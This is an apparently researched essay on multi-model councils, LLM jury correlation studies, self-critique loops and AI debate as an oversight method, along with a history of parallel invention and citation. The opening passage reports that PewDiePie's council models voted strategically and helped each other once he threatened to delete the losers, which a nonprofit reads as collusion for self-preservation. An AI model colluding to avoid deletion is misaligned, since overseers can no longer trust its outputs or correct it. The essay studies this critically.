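Kjellberg says in the video that only a couple of council members were useful and that nobody ever voted for the others, according to PC Gamer's *PewDiePie creates an AI council, appoints himself supreme leader*. He told the members that he would delete the losers, and he says they then "started voting strategically—helping each other even!" Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie goes all-in on self-hosting AI using modded GPUs* reports that he solved the problem by switching to a smaller model. He then built "The Swarm", 64 small models running at once, which overloaded his chat interface.

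Kjellberg's eight voters were all the same model, and each was also a candidate. This made the setup closer to sampling one model eight times and having it grade the samples than to a jury like Verga's panel. The coverage of the video mentions no paper or earlier project that gave Kjellberg the idea.

*PewDiePie saw AI collusion in the wild*, by the nonprofit CivAI, describes the members as colluding for self-preservation, even if it meant worse answers. That may be right, but neither CivAI nor the press reports give vote counts from before and after Kjellberg announced the rule. Eight copies of one model that read the same threat might also change their votes in the same way without coordinating. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to put the same questions to the council with and without the threat, and check whether votes moved from better answers to those of members at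 risk.

Luck also complicates the deletion rule. Suppose all eight answers are equally good and each member votes at random for one of the other seven. A given member then has a (6/7)⁷ = 34% chance of getting no votes on a question, so two or three members would typically get none. The chance that a given member still has no votes after five questions is only about 0.5%. A few rounds are therefore enough to tell unlucky members from those that give bad answers, as long as the voters can recognise a good answer.

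### Karpathy's council

About three weeks later, Karpathy put a program called llm-council on the code-sharing site GitHub. VentureBeat describes how it works:

1. The program sends the user's question to four models from different companies: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.
2. Each model receives the others' answers without their names and ranks them for accuracy and insight.
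3. A "chairman", Gemini 3 by default, reads the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes the final response.

The chairman does not have to follow the ranking, so Condorcet's theorem has little bearing on the final response. The chairman could follow the majority, choose the lowest-ranked answer or make a mistake that no member had made.

Karpathy wrote the program so he could read books with several models, and said he would not support it. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), published the day after the release, reproduces his description. The description names the models and the service that connects to them but doesn't mention any earlier paper or council.

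Both main parts of the design had precedents. Models had ranked each other's answers in the 2023 peer-ranking paper and in *Language Model Council*. The April 2025 blog post *Building a Distributed AI Network of Diverse, Emergent Intelligences* describes older ensembles in which one model combined the others' outputs into a final answer. Its author suspects that these ensembles never caught on because single models were improving so quickly.

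On 5 December a reader commented under the Language Log post, "PewDiePie already did this". Kjellberg did have a council first, but Karpathy's used different models, anonymous rankings and a chairman, and did not delete any members. There is no evidence either way on whether Karpathy had seen the video or the papers, so it is unknown whether he reinvented peer ranking independently. The shared name is weak evidence of a connection, since "council" is an obvious word for a group that deliberates.

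Karpathy's impression was that the models often ranked another model's answer above their own. When he read book chapters with the council, they consistently praised GPT-5.1 most and Claude least, while he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. VentureBeat interprets this as a shared bias towards long answers. The disagreement also reflects one reader's taste, and Karpathy published no comparison of the chairman's responses with those of the best single member.

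Rohit Krishnan ran a small test of the design in June 2026, described in *LLM councils show groupthink* (Krishnan, 2026). He gave several models 16 open-ended prompts, half on strategy and half on writing. He then produced final answers in three ways: one model blended the models' answers, llm-council reviewed and combined them, or a selector picked one answer unchanged. A model broke the answers into separate ideas, and two judges rated the ideas without knowing where they came from.

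The council kept 24% of the good ideas that only one model had thought of, compared with 22% for plain blending and about 37% for the selector. It kept about a third of the good ideas that several models shared. One lost idea was a data-recovery plan that asked users to confirm doubtful details the next time they logged in. Krishnan compares the council's apparent bias toward shared ideas to a 1980s finding by the psychologists Stasser and Titus that groups tend to discuss what several members already know. His sample of shared ideas was small, so the evidence for this bias is only suggestive. The evidence that most unusual ideas were lost is stronger, though a final answer that kept every idea would hardly be readable.

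### Nine judges and then 32

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, measured how far real panels of models fall short of independence. The panel had nine judges from seven companies: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. For each item in these three tests, 100 people had given answers, and the most common one counted as correct. On the fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt. Kohli used 1,000 items from each test.

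| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin well within the noise. But users can't switch to the best judge without an answer key to identify it.

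Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

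Kohli also tried cleverer ways of counting the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. These results don't contradict the proof by Balasubramanian and colleagues, which covers a method that is given the exact pattern of dependence between judges, as the number of judges grows. Kohli had only nine judges and had to estimate the pattern from data.

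Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' "shared mistakes" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The correlation was also highest of the four tests on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. People are not fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six votes on the three sentence tests.

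These results seem to clash with Verga's. Kohli says this is because Verga's team compared the panel with the average judge, when it should have used the best one. That isn't quite accurate, since Verga's team reported each member separately and the panel narrowly beat the best member on two of three datasets. The narrow margins still fit Kohli's conclusion well. Most of the panel's advantage was over GPT-4, which wasn't a member and had a poor prompt.

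Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three sentence tests and found them worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. Their models differed from Kohli's, so the small drop from the nine-judge figures means little, but the 23 extra judges clearly didn't add much.

They also proposed a measure of how well a panel estimates the share of people who choose each label, rather than just the majority's choice. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose one label, 30 another and 10 a third. A few people picked at random would give a rough estimate of these shares, and more people would give a better one. If *m* random human labels have an expected squared error of *J*/*m*, then a panel with a squared error of *E* is worth *J*/*E* people. By this measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.75 on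 SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. An unlimited supply of similar judges would raise these figures to only about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This made the panels' errors more diverse and raised accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, while the ones they replaced ranked between first and sixth. A weaker judge can therefore be more useful to a panel than a stronger one if it makes different mistakes from the other members.

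Another option is to choose a new jury for each text. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo trained a program to predict which of ten judges would agree with human experts about a particular text, then gave those judges more weight. This matched the experts' rankings better than fixed juries did. Performance peaked at about five to eight judges and fell slightly with more. The program learns from expert scores, so it reduces the need for human judgment but doesn't remove it.

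### When every judge agrees

Correlated errors make even a unanimous vote less reliable. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Ullah and Serwadda tested unanimity on computer code, which can be checked by running it. They had 15 open models write database queries for 82 tasks, and ran each query on ten databases to see whether it gave the same results as a query written by a person. The six best models then judged the 492 queries that they had written themselves. Ullah and Serwadda tried all 63 possible juries of one to six models, and scored each jury as the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of wrong queries it accepted. This score, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect jury and 0 for one that can't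 tell correct queries from wrong ones.

The best single judges scored just under 0.4, and some accepted nearly everything, including more than 60% of the wrong queries. Unanimous pairs and trios did slightly better. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Results varied a lot among juries of the same size, depending on which models were on them. The model codellama:34b scored about zero when it judged its own queries. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting, so their results can't show that unanimity is the better rule.

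Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied what happens when every judge accepts the same false claim, which they call false consensus. They took true statements from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false versions by changing a number or swapping a name. Three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B) then judged the claims without looking anything up. To see whether the judges' blind spots overlapped, Zhou and Lin divided the observed rate of false consensus by the rate that independent errors would produce:

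lift = *q*_observed / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃)

Here *pⱼ* is the share of false claims that judge *j* accepts. The calculation includes only false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, caught, so that impossible items wouldn't inflate the result. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the claims with a changed number, 3.13 times the independent rate. They accepted only 3.1% of the claims with a swapped name, but that was 18.13 times the independent rate.

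Many systems send an item to a person or a better model when the judges disagree. This can't catch errors when all the judges agree on the wrong answer. In a separate test on claims with changed numbers, the majority accepted 42.7% of the false claims and 58.1% of the true ones. Requiring unanimity cut these figures to 20.1% and 27.3%, but made the jury worse at telling true claims from false ones as measured by Youden's *J*, which fell from 0.15 to 0.07. Looking up the facts only when the judges disagreed still let through the 20.1% of false claims that all the judges had accepted.

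Giving the same judges a trusted reference text eliminated the false consensus. It also cut the number of false science claims that all three judges accepted from ten to zero, out of 190. Using much larger models instead of references did not help, as that panel unanimously accepted 21 of the 190. But references made judges worse at catching claims that contradicted themselves. A majority of judges accepted 13.8% of these false claims with references and 1.3% without them, probably because the references led them to check each claim against the text instead of checking it for contradictions.

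This may help to explain why Cohere's panel did so well. In the question-answering tests, its judges were given a reference answer, whereas Kohli's had to decide without one. With a good reference, each small judge already agreed closely with the human graders, so voting had few errors left to correct.

### What the councils could have revealed

Neither Kjellberg nor Karpathy could have seen correlated errors in everyday use, because they asked questions without known answers and couldn't tell when their models agreed on a wrong one. A small test would have been enough to measure the correlation. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 items, so Karpathy could have run his four models on 200 questions with an answer key and compared their mistakes. If the average correlation between their errors had been 0.44, the four models would have been worth 1.7 independent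 votes. Kjellberg's eight copies would have been worth fewer than two at the same correlation, and the errors of copies of a single model are probably more correlated than that.

The same 200 questions would have shown whether the council beat its best member. Krishnan's finding about lost ideas was even easier to make, because it only required comparing the members' answers with the chairman's. Karpathy did notice that the models' shared taste differed from his own, and a careful user can spot a problem like that without an answer key.

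In the 2026 studies of juries by Kohli, Zhou and Lin, Ullah and Serwadda, and Li, Yu and Li, the judges labeled items separately with nothing at stake, so they had no incentive to vote for anything except the answer they rated best. Kjellberg's panel members were told that their votes would decide which of them was deleted, so Kjellberg may have found something that those studies could not have. A company that drops its lowest-rated models from a panel would create a similar incentive if it told them so.

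## Models that criticise answers, their own or another model's

A critic writes down what is wrong with an answer so that the model that wrote it can try to produce a better one, whereas a vote can only choose among answers already produced. Alignment researchers proposed using models as critics in 2018 and had the technique working with language models by 2022. Eight more versions appeared between 20 March and 30 May 2023, and most of their creators openly drew on earlier work. The technique worked best when a check that didn't rely on a model's judgement, such as a software test, showed which answers were wrong.

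### The loop

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. A model answers a question.
2. A critic reads the question and the answer, and writes an objection.
3. The model reads the objection and revises its answer.

A program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the critic has no objection or the rounds run out.

In self-critique, one model does all three steps. It has no new facts when it criticises its answer, but it now has a complete answer to check, and spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding one. This fails if the model misread the question, because it will probably misread it again. A second model was trained differently and may notice other things, but model juries make correlated errors, which suggests that it will share many of the first model's mistakes. In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge. Each can strengthen its case by exposing the other's mistakes,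 but the judge may believe the more persuasive side even if it is wrong.

Any critic can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model correctly answers 29 to the bus problem, and the critic wrongly objects that nobody got off at the stops. If the model defers to the critic, it will change its answer to 41.

Whether the loop helps overall depends on how often each thing happens. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the loop fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

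*p*′ = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The loop raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*f* > *ph*, where *p* is the share of first answers that are right, *f* is the share of wrong answers the loop fixes, and *h* is the share of right answers it spoils. When half of the first answers are right, the loop has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. When 90% are right, it has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate it spoils right ones, so a better model needs a much more careful critic.

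### Debate, critique and a constitution

A person may accept a bad answer because its flaw is too subtle to notice. Another system could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that objection. Irving, Christiano and Amodei turned this regress into a zero-sum game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

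"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear about beaches or the weather, because a good debater picks the line of argument that the opponent can't answer.

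The three researchers, then at OpenAI, supported the idea with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human with a judge *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If it only has to check an answer that comes with evidence, it can handle the class NP. If it judges a debate, the right answer is yes when

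∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

The first debater has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first debater has a further reply, and so on until the judge accepts. With perfect players and a polynomial number of turns, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Counting prime numbers illustrates the gain. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them lie in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

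The proof assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. With real debaters, the method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test. Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs with opposing goals chose which pixels to reveal to a simple classifier, and its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train models, which would then answer questions without a debate each time.

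In early debate experiments, people played the debaters because language models weren't yet good enough. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes OpenAI experiments from 2020 in which people debated physics questions with counterintuitive answers, and later experiments with debates of one or two turns about long reading passages. In the paper's own experiments, debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read in full. Judges gave probabilities, so a judge who found a debate confusing could express low confidence instead of guessing.

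In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, trained models to criticise answers. They cite debate as one of the proposals behind their work. The models learned from human examples of several linked tasks, including answering a question about a passage, criticising the answer and revising it in light of the criticism. In one case, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique correctly identified the setting as a video game, and the revised summary included the correction.

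The critiques were mainly meant to help people check answers. Reviewers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see eight critiques from the model. The team also had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. One worry was that reviewers would simply accept the model's objections, but the summaries' authors considered 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid with help and 73% without.

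The paper also reported two less encouraging results that matter for what came later. A model could often tell that an answer was bad without being able to say what was wrong with it, and the team found no clear sign that this gap was shrinking in larger models. When the team held computing constant, revising an answer with the best of several critiques did about as well as picking the best of eight fresh answers, and picking the best of eight direct rewrites seemed to do better than either. Readers in June 2022 therefore had reason to doubt that the critique itself was producing the improvement.

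Six months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) fully automated the loop in *Constitutional AI*. A model at Anthropic answered a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, then criticised and revised its answer four times, each time using a principle chosen at random from a written list of 16. The team then trained a new model on the revisions.

One prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store. The first answer gave practical advice. The first revision, the only useful one, advised against stealing and suggested food banks. The second critique called this answer perfect, but the loop continued. By the fourth round, the critic objected that mentioning the law might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the prompt suggested a child was asking, and the revision dropped the point that theft is illegal.

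Bai's team also tested whether models needed to write a critique before revising. Doing so helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the team kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

These researchers knew each other's work and acknowledged adapting it, so this was not independent reinvention. Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2018 debate paper and *Constitutional AI*, and the later paper thanks his debate co-author Paul Christiano for discussions. Bai and colleagues cite the debate proposal and describe the methods of Saunders and colleagues as very similar to their own critique step.

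### Five versions in eleven days

The spring 2023 cluster started on 20 March with *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Its system is for agents, programs that use a language model to take actions over many steps. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model writes a note about what went wrong. The actor reads the last few notes before trying again.

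In one household simulation, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It looked for the mug first, tried to use a lamp that was on another desk, and failed. It then wrote a note that it should have found the lamp first, and included the lamp's location. On the second attempt it went straight to that desk and succeeded.

With this method, GPT-4's score on a set of Python programming problems rose from 80% to 91%. The model wrote its own tests, ran them, and reflected on any that failed. Shinn's team then removed one part at a time on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 68% with both tests and reflection, 60% with tests alone, and 52% with reflection alone. The gains and losses are only four problems each, so the exact figures mean little. A plausible explanation for the drop to 52% is that, without tests, the model couldn't tell when its program was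 already correct and kept making harmful edits.

Bad tests also lowered the score on another Python set, from 80.1% to 77.1%. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on the first set. On trivia questions, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one and sent the agent only a right-or-wrong signal, which a user with a new question can't provide.

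Eric Jang heard about Reflexion from an acquaintance and published a blog post about it within days, on 26 March. He wanted to know whether a model could correct itself without any outside signal. He asked each model for a poem that didn't rhyme, got one that did, and asked whether it met the assignment. GPT-4 replied that its poem didn't and wrote another with fewer rhymes. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude answered that their rhyming poems did.

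Jang's arithmetic example was less encouraging. GPT-4 multiplied 53,467 by 76,935 and got 4,114,576,045. When he asked whether this was right, it answered no and gave 4,112,858,045, which is also wrong; the correct product is 4,113,483,645. Jang called his examples anecdotal. He also discussed Constitutional AI and OpenAI's work on critiques, and remarked that people had repeatedly re-implemented the idea behind them. He acknowledged that he had adapted Reflexion, replacing its evaluator with a single plain question.

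Three more papers came out on about 30 March. Their serial numbers on the preprint server are within 600 of one another.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model *M* for every step. Given a task *x* and a draft *yₜ*, it writes feedback and then a new draft:

*fbₜ* = *M*(*x*, *yₜ*)

*yₜ*₊₁ = *M*(*x*, *yₜ*, *fbₜ*)

Self-Refine tested up to four rounds of self-feedback and revision on seven tasks. On chat replies, raters preferred GPT-4's revised version to its first 74.6% of the time. Specific feedback helped most. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. People also preferred the revised outputs to four separate first attempts, which is evidence that the gain came from more than extra tries.

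Maths was the exception, with GPT-4 rising only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 not improving. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When something outside the model flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 percentage points. The team also read 35 cases in maths and programming where the loop had failed. In 61% the feedback suggested the wrong fix, in 33% it misidentified where the error was, and in only 6% did the model apply a good suggestion incorrectly.

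Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, called their version "recursively criticise and improve" (RCI). In one of their maths problems, Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice the siblings' combined salary. The model correctly calculated the mother's salary as $30,000 but gave that as the family's total. When Kim's team asked it to review its answer and find problems, it replied that it had left out Valerie and her brother, and it corrected the total to $45,000.

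RCI raised the model's score on GSM8K, the grade-school maths test, from 78.0% to 85.4%. But the program stopped the loop as soon as an answer matched the answer key, so no critique could spoil a right answer. In the terms used above, *h* was zero and *f* was about 34%. If the loop had also spoiled 10% of the right answers, the gain would have disappeared. Kim and colleagues report that without the key, RCI matched a plain prompt on half of their tests and did worse on the others.

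The third paper, DERA, gave GPT-4 two roles in a medical setting. A "researcher" points out what matters in a case, and a "decider" chooses what to change in the draft. According to the AI Explained YouTube video *GPT 4 Can Improve Itself*, physicians preferred the care summary written after this dialogue to GPT-4's first draft by 90% to 10%.

### Who had read what

Ten days is too short to design and run a study on seven tasks, so the projects behind the three 30 March papers must have been under way before Reflexion came out. The recent release of GPT-4 also helped make all three projects possible, because earlier models were poor at criticising themselves. But the three teams had access to a source that already contained the technique, which weakens the case that they invented it independently.

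Madaan and colleagues cite Saunders's critique paper, *Constitutional AI* and Reflexion, but not the debate paper. They describe their method as the only one in which a model gives feedback on its own output so that the same model can refine it. This is wrong, because Bai's team had done that three months earlier. Their narrower contribution was to show that the loop works when a user asks a question, on many kinds of task and without training. Kim's team also introduce RCI by pointing to earlier demonstrations that models can find their own errors. Both teams adapted the older idea, acknowledged doing so, and worked in parallel.

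Reflexion is harder to classify. The October 2023 version cites Self-Refine, RCI, DERA and a Substack post by Noah Goodman. At least three of these works are newer than Reflexion's first version, so the team must have added those citations in a revision. The team was evidently willing to credit others, but this version cites none of the three alignment papers. The team's background was in agents that learn by trial and error, where feedback after a failed attempt is an old idea. Reflexion's procedure also differs from Bai's in its stored notes and its evaluator. Shinn's team may have arrived at self-critique independently, as may DERA's, but a missing citation can't establish that in either case.

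A few days after the three papers, the video *GPT 4 Can Improve Itself* covered Reflexion, DERA and RCI. Its presenter, Philip, had also discussed Reflexion with Shinn. In the video he demonstrated self-critique with examples that he said he had found by experimenting. In one, he asked GPT-4 for a poem in which every word begins with E, then asked, "Did the poem meet the assignment?" Jang had asked GPT-4 the same question, word for word, about a poem a week earlier. The video's transcript doesn't mention Jang. Philip had probably seen Jang's post or something derived from it, because "assignment" is an odd term for a request to a chatbot, though he could have chosen the same words independently.

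### SmartGPT

In May 2023 the same channel presented a system of its own. *GPT 4 is Smarter than You Think* describes how SmartGPT works:

1. Ask GPT-4 the question three times, each time telling it to work the answer out step by step.
2. Ask GPT-4, as a "researcher", to find the flaws in the three answers.
3. Ask GPT-4, as a "resolver", to decide which answer is best and improve it.

Philip credits chain-of-thought research for the first step and reflection for the second, and says DERA inspired the dialogue between researcher and resolver. SmartGPT therefore adapts and combines several existing techniques, as he acknowledges. About two and a half years before Kjellberg's and Karpathy's councils, he also imagined extending it into a "council of advisors", with GPT-4 playing mathematicians, judges and other experts.

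He tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and picked ones he expected GPT-4 to find hard. He had no API access to GPT-4, so he pasted in every prompt by hand and was limited to 25 messages every three hours.

| Subject | Questions | Plain question | Step by step (average) | SmartGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 25 | 68% | 74–75% | 84% |
| College mathematics | 15 | 40% | 53.5% | 60% |

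In formal logic, SmartGPT got 21 questions right and the plain prompt got 17. In mathematics, the scores were 9 and 6. The step-by-step prompt alone produced about half of the improvement, or more than half in mathematics, so the researcher and resolver added two or three correct answers in formal logic and one in mathematics. From these results, Philip suggested that such a system could halve GPT-4's errors and reach about 93% on the whole exam. The sample was far too small to support that, and he had chosen the subjects himself.

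He also had three answers to every question and could have taken a majority vote, but he doesn't report a score for one in the video. Without that score, nobody can tell whether the critique improved on self-consistency, which would have taken less work.

The follow-up, AI Explained's *SmartGPT* (2023), came out on 28 August. Philip worked with the machine learning engineer Josh Stapleton, who automated the tests. They dropped the researcher and resolver because running them would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and someone would have had to find the final answers in pages of discussion. Instead, *SmartGPT* took a majority vote over nine answers and improved the worked examples given to the model in 21 subjects that needed more thought.

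This version scored 88.4% on 2,850 questions, compared with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 on the full exam. The lead is larger than sampling error would explain, though newer versions of GPT-4 may account for some of it. The system became known for reflection, but this result, its best supported, came from self-consistency rather than critique. The pair also found at least 80 faulty questions in the exam, which mattered because the record depended on a two-point lead. Researchers who later rechecked 5,700 of the exam's questions estimated that 6.49% contained errors.

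### Two debate papers in one week

Yilun Du and colleagues at MIT and Google published a paper on "multiagent debate" on 23 May 2023. In their method, several copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, the copies usually give the same answer. Tian Liang and colleagues published another paper on debate on 30 May. Their debaters argue against each other while a third model judges and decides when to stop. They said this addressed a weakness of self-reflection, in which a model that has become confident in an answer stops coming up with alternatives.

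Du's method shares a name with Liang's but has no opposing sides or judge, and is closer to several models criticising one another's drafts. Liang's is much closer to the 2018 game, with a model in place of the human judge.

A week was too short for either team to build its experiments in response to the other's paper. Both knew the recent work on self-reflection, and debate was a familiar idea, so they most likely worked in parallel from a shared source. This isn't certain, because one team could have learned of the other's work through a talk or an early draft, which would leave no trace. Du's team cite Irving's paper as the work most similar to theirs, so their method can't count as an independent invention of AI debate, though it is less clear how much they took from it.

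| Version | First public | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues) | 20 March 2023 | Open; no alignment work cited |
| Jang's blog post | 26 March | Acknowledged adaptation of Reflexion |
| Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues) | About 30 March | Acknowledged adaptation, with an overstated claim to be the only one |
| RCI (Kim and colleagues) | About 30 March | Acknowledged adaptation |
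| DERA | About 30 March | Open |
| SmartGPT | May | Acknowledged adaptation of several papers |
| Du and colleagues | 23 May | Probably parallel to Liang; cites the 2018 debate paper |
| Liang and colleagues | 30 May | Probably parallel to Du |

### Self-correction without an answer key

Jie Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, examined the cluster's claims in October 2023. They pointed out that several reported gains depended on using the right answer to decide when to stop correcting, and they repeated the tests without it. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. The model had so few errors to fix that changing a small share of its right answers to wrong ones outweighed all its corrections. Kim's team had found the same problem in their own data but reported it in a few sentences about their set-up.

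The results were mixed for agents as well. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) reran RCI on simple web tasks with different numbers of self-criticism rounds. With the other settings as recommended, going from no rounds to one raised success at ticking the right checkboxes from 87% to 97%, but lowered success at clicking a button from 100% to 87% and at clicking a link from 98% to 89%. A button task leaves little to improve, so nearly every change made in response to criticism makes the result worse.

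Later systems tried to give the critic evidence to base its objections on. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, contrasts Self-Refine's loop with CRITIC, a method that must check its objections with a search engine or by running code before it accepts a revision. *Re-ReST* (2024) cites Huang's finding and moves reflection into training, where reliable feedback is easier to get. If an agent has no such feedback when it is in use, the paper suggests having it reflect on every answer and then taking a vote over the original and revised versions, so a bad critique adds one wrong vote instead of replacing a right answer.

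### Debate against a plain vote

A debate between three copies of a model over two rounds of revision produces nine answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote over nine separate samples, a method called self-consistency. Huang's team ran this comparison on GSM8K. Du's debate method scored 83.0%, and self-consistency scored 88.2%.

Studies in 2025 mostly agreed. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. The methods often failed to beat self-consistency, even when they used more computing, though mixing different models in one debate helped. Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li separated the exchange of arguments from the final vote and found that the vote accounted for most of the gain. Their explanation is a mathematical model in which an agent's confidence in the right answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected value after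 the next round equals its current value. In this model, reading the other answers moves some agents towards the truth and others away from it, with no improvement on average.

This is evidence against using debate to get more right answers out of equally capable models. It is much less relevant to the 2018 proposal, which aimed to help a judge who knows less than the debaters. Voting doesn't help that judge if the models all make the same mistake or have a reason to mislead.

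*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested that case in October 2026. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time based on their prior beliefs and 57.6% of the time after a debate. A single expert arguing for one answer brought no such improvement. The starting figure is below the 50% expected from guessing between two positions, which suggests that people's first impressions of the questions misled them. Combining several human judges by a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

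When weaker language models replaced the human judges, debate gave no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes made the judges less accurate. Adding more of these judges didn't significantly help either. People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues had planned to train models to predict human verdicts and judge most debates.

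## How research papers cite earlier work, and what they miss

Authors cite earlier work to credit it, support a claim or direct the reader to something worth reading. When a paper leaves out an earlier version of a technique, its inventor doesn't get credit. The omission also spreads to later papers, because researchers often look for related work in the reference lists of papers they already know. AI papers have cited younger and younger work since about 2014. This could mean that authors neglect old ideas or just that most of the field is new, and the citation data don't fully settle which.

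### How an idea drops out of view

Researchers can miss earlier work because it used different terms. In early 2022, someone searching for papers on voting over sampled answers had little chance of finding minimum Bayes risk decoding, because the people who worked on it wrote about risk and loss. Researchers can also miss work from other fields. Those who named LLM-as-judge overlooked the graders that translation researchers called metrics. Ideas that were never written up as papers, like the AI Dungeon players' trick, don't appear in the databases that academics search.

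Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, define "citational amnesia" as the tendency not to cite enough good, relevant work that is more than a few years old. They concede that nobody can measure this directly, because only an expert can judge what is relevant, good or enough. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, add that some forgetting is useful because it makes room for new ideas.

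### The age of references

Researchers can measure the age of a citation, which is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited one. For example, a 2021 paper that cites one work from 2019 and another from 2009 has an average reference age of (2 + 12) / 2 = 7 years.

Singh and colleagues measured the age of the works cited in 71,568 papers from the ACL Anthology, the archive of computational linguistics. About 62% of the cited papers were from the previous five years and about 17% were more than ten years old. Papers attracted the most citations one year after publication, and the number then halved about every four years. Kumar and Byrne's 2004 paper on minimum Bayes risk decoding was 18 years old when Google's self-consistency paper came out. At that rate, a paper that old gets about a twentieth of the citations it got at its peak.

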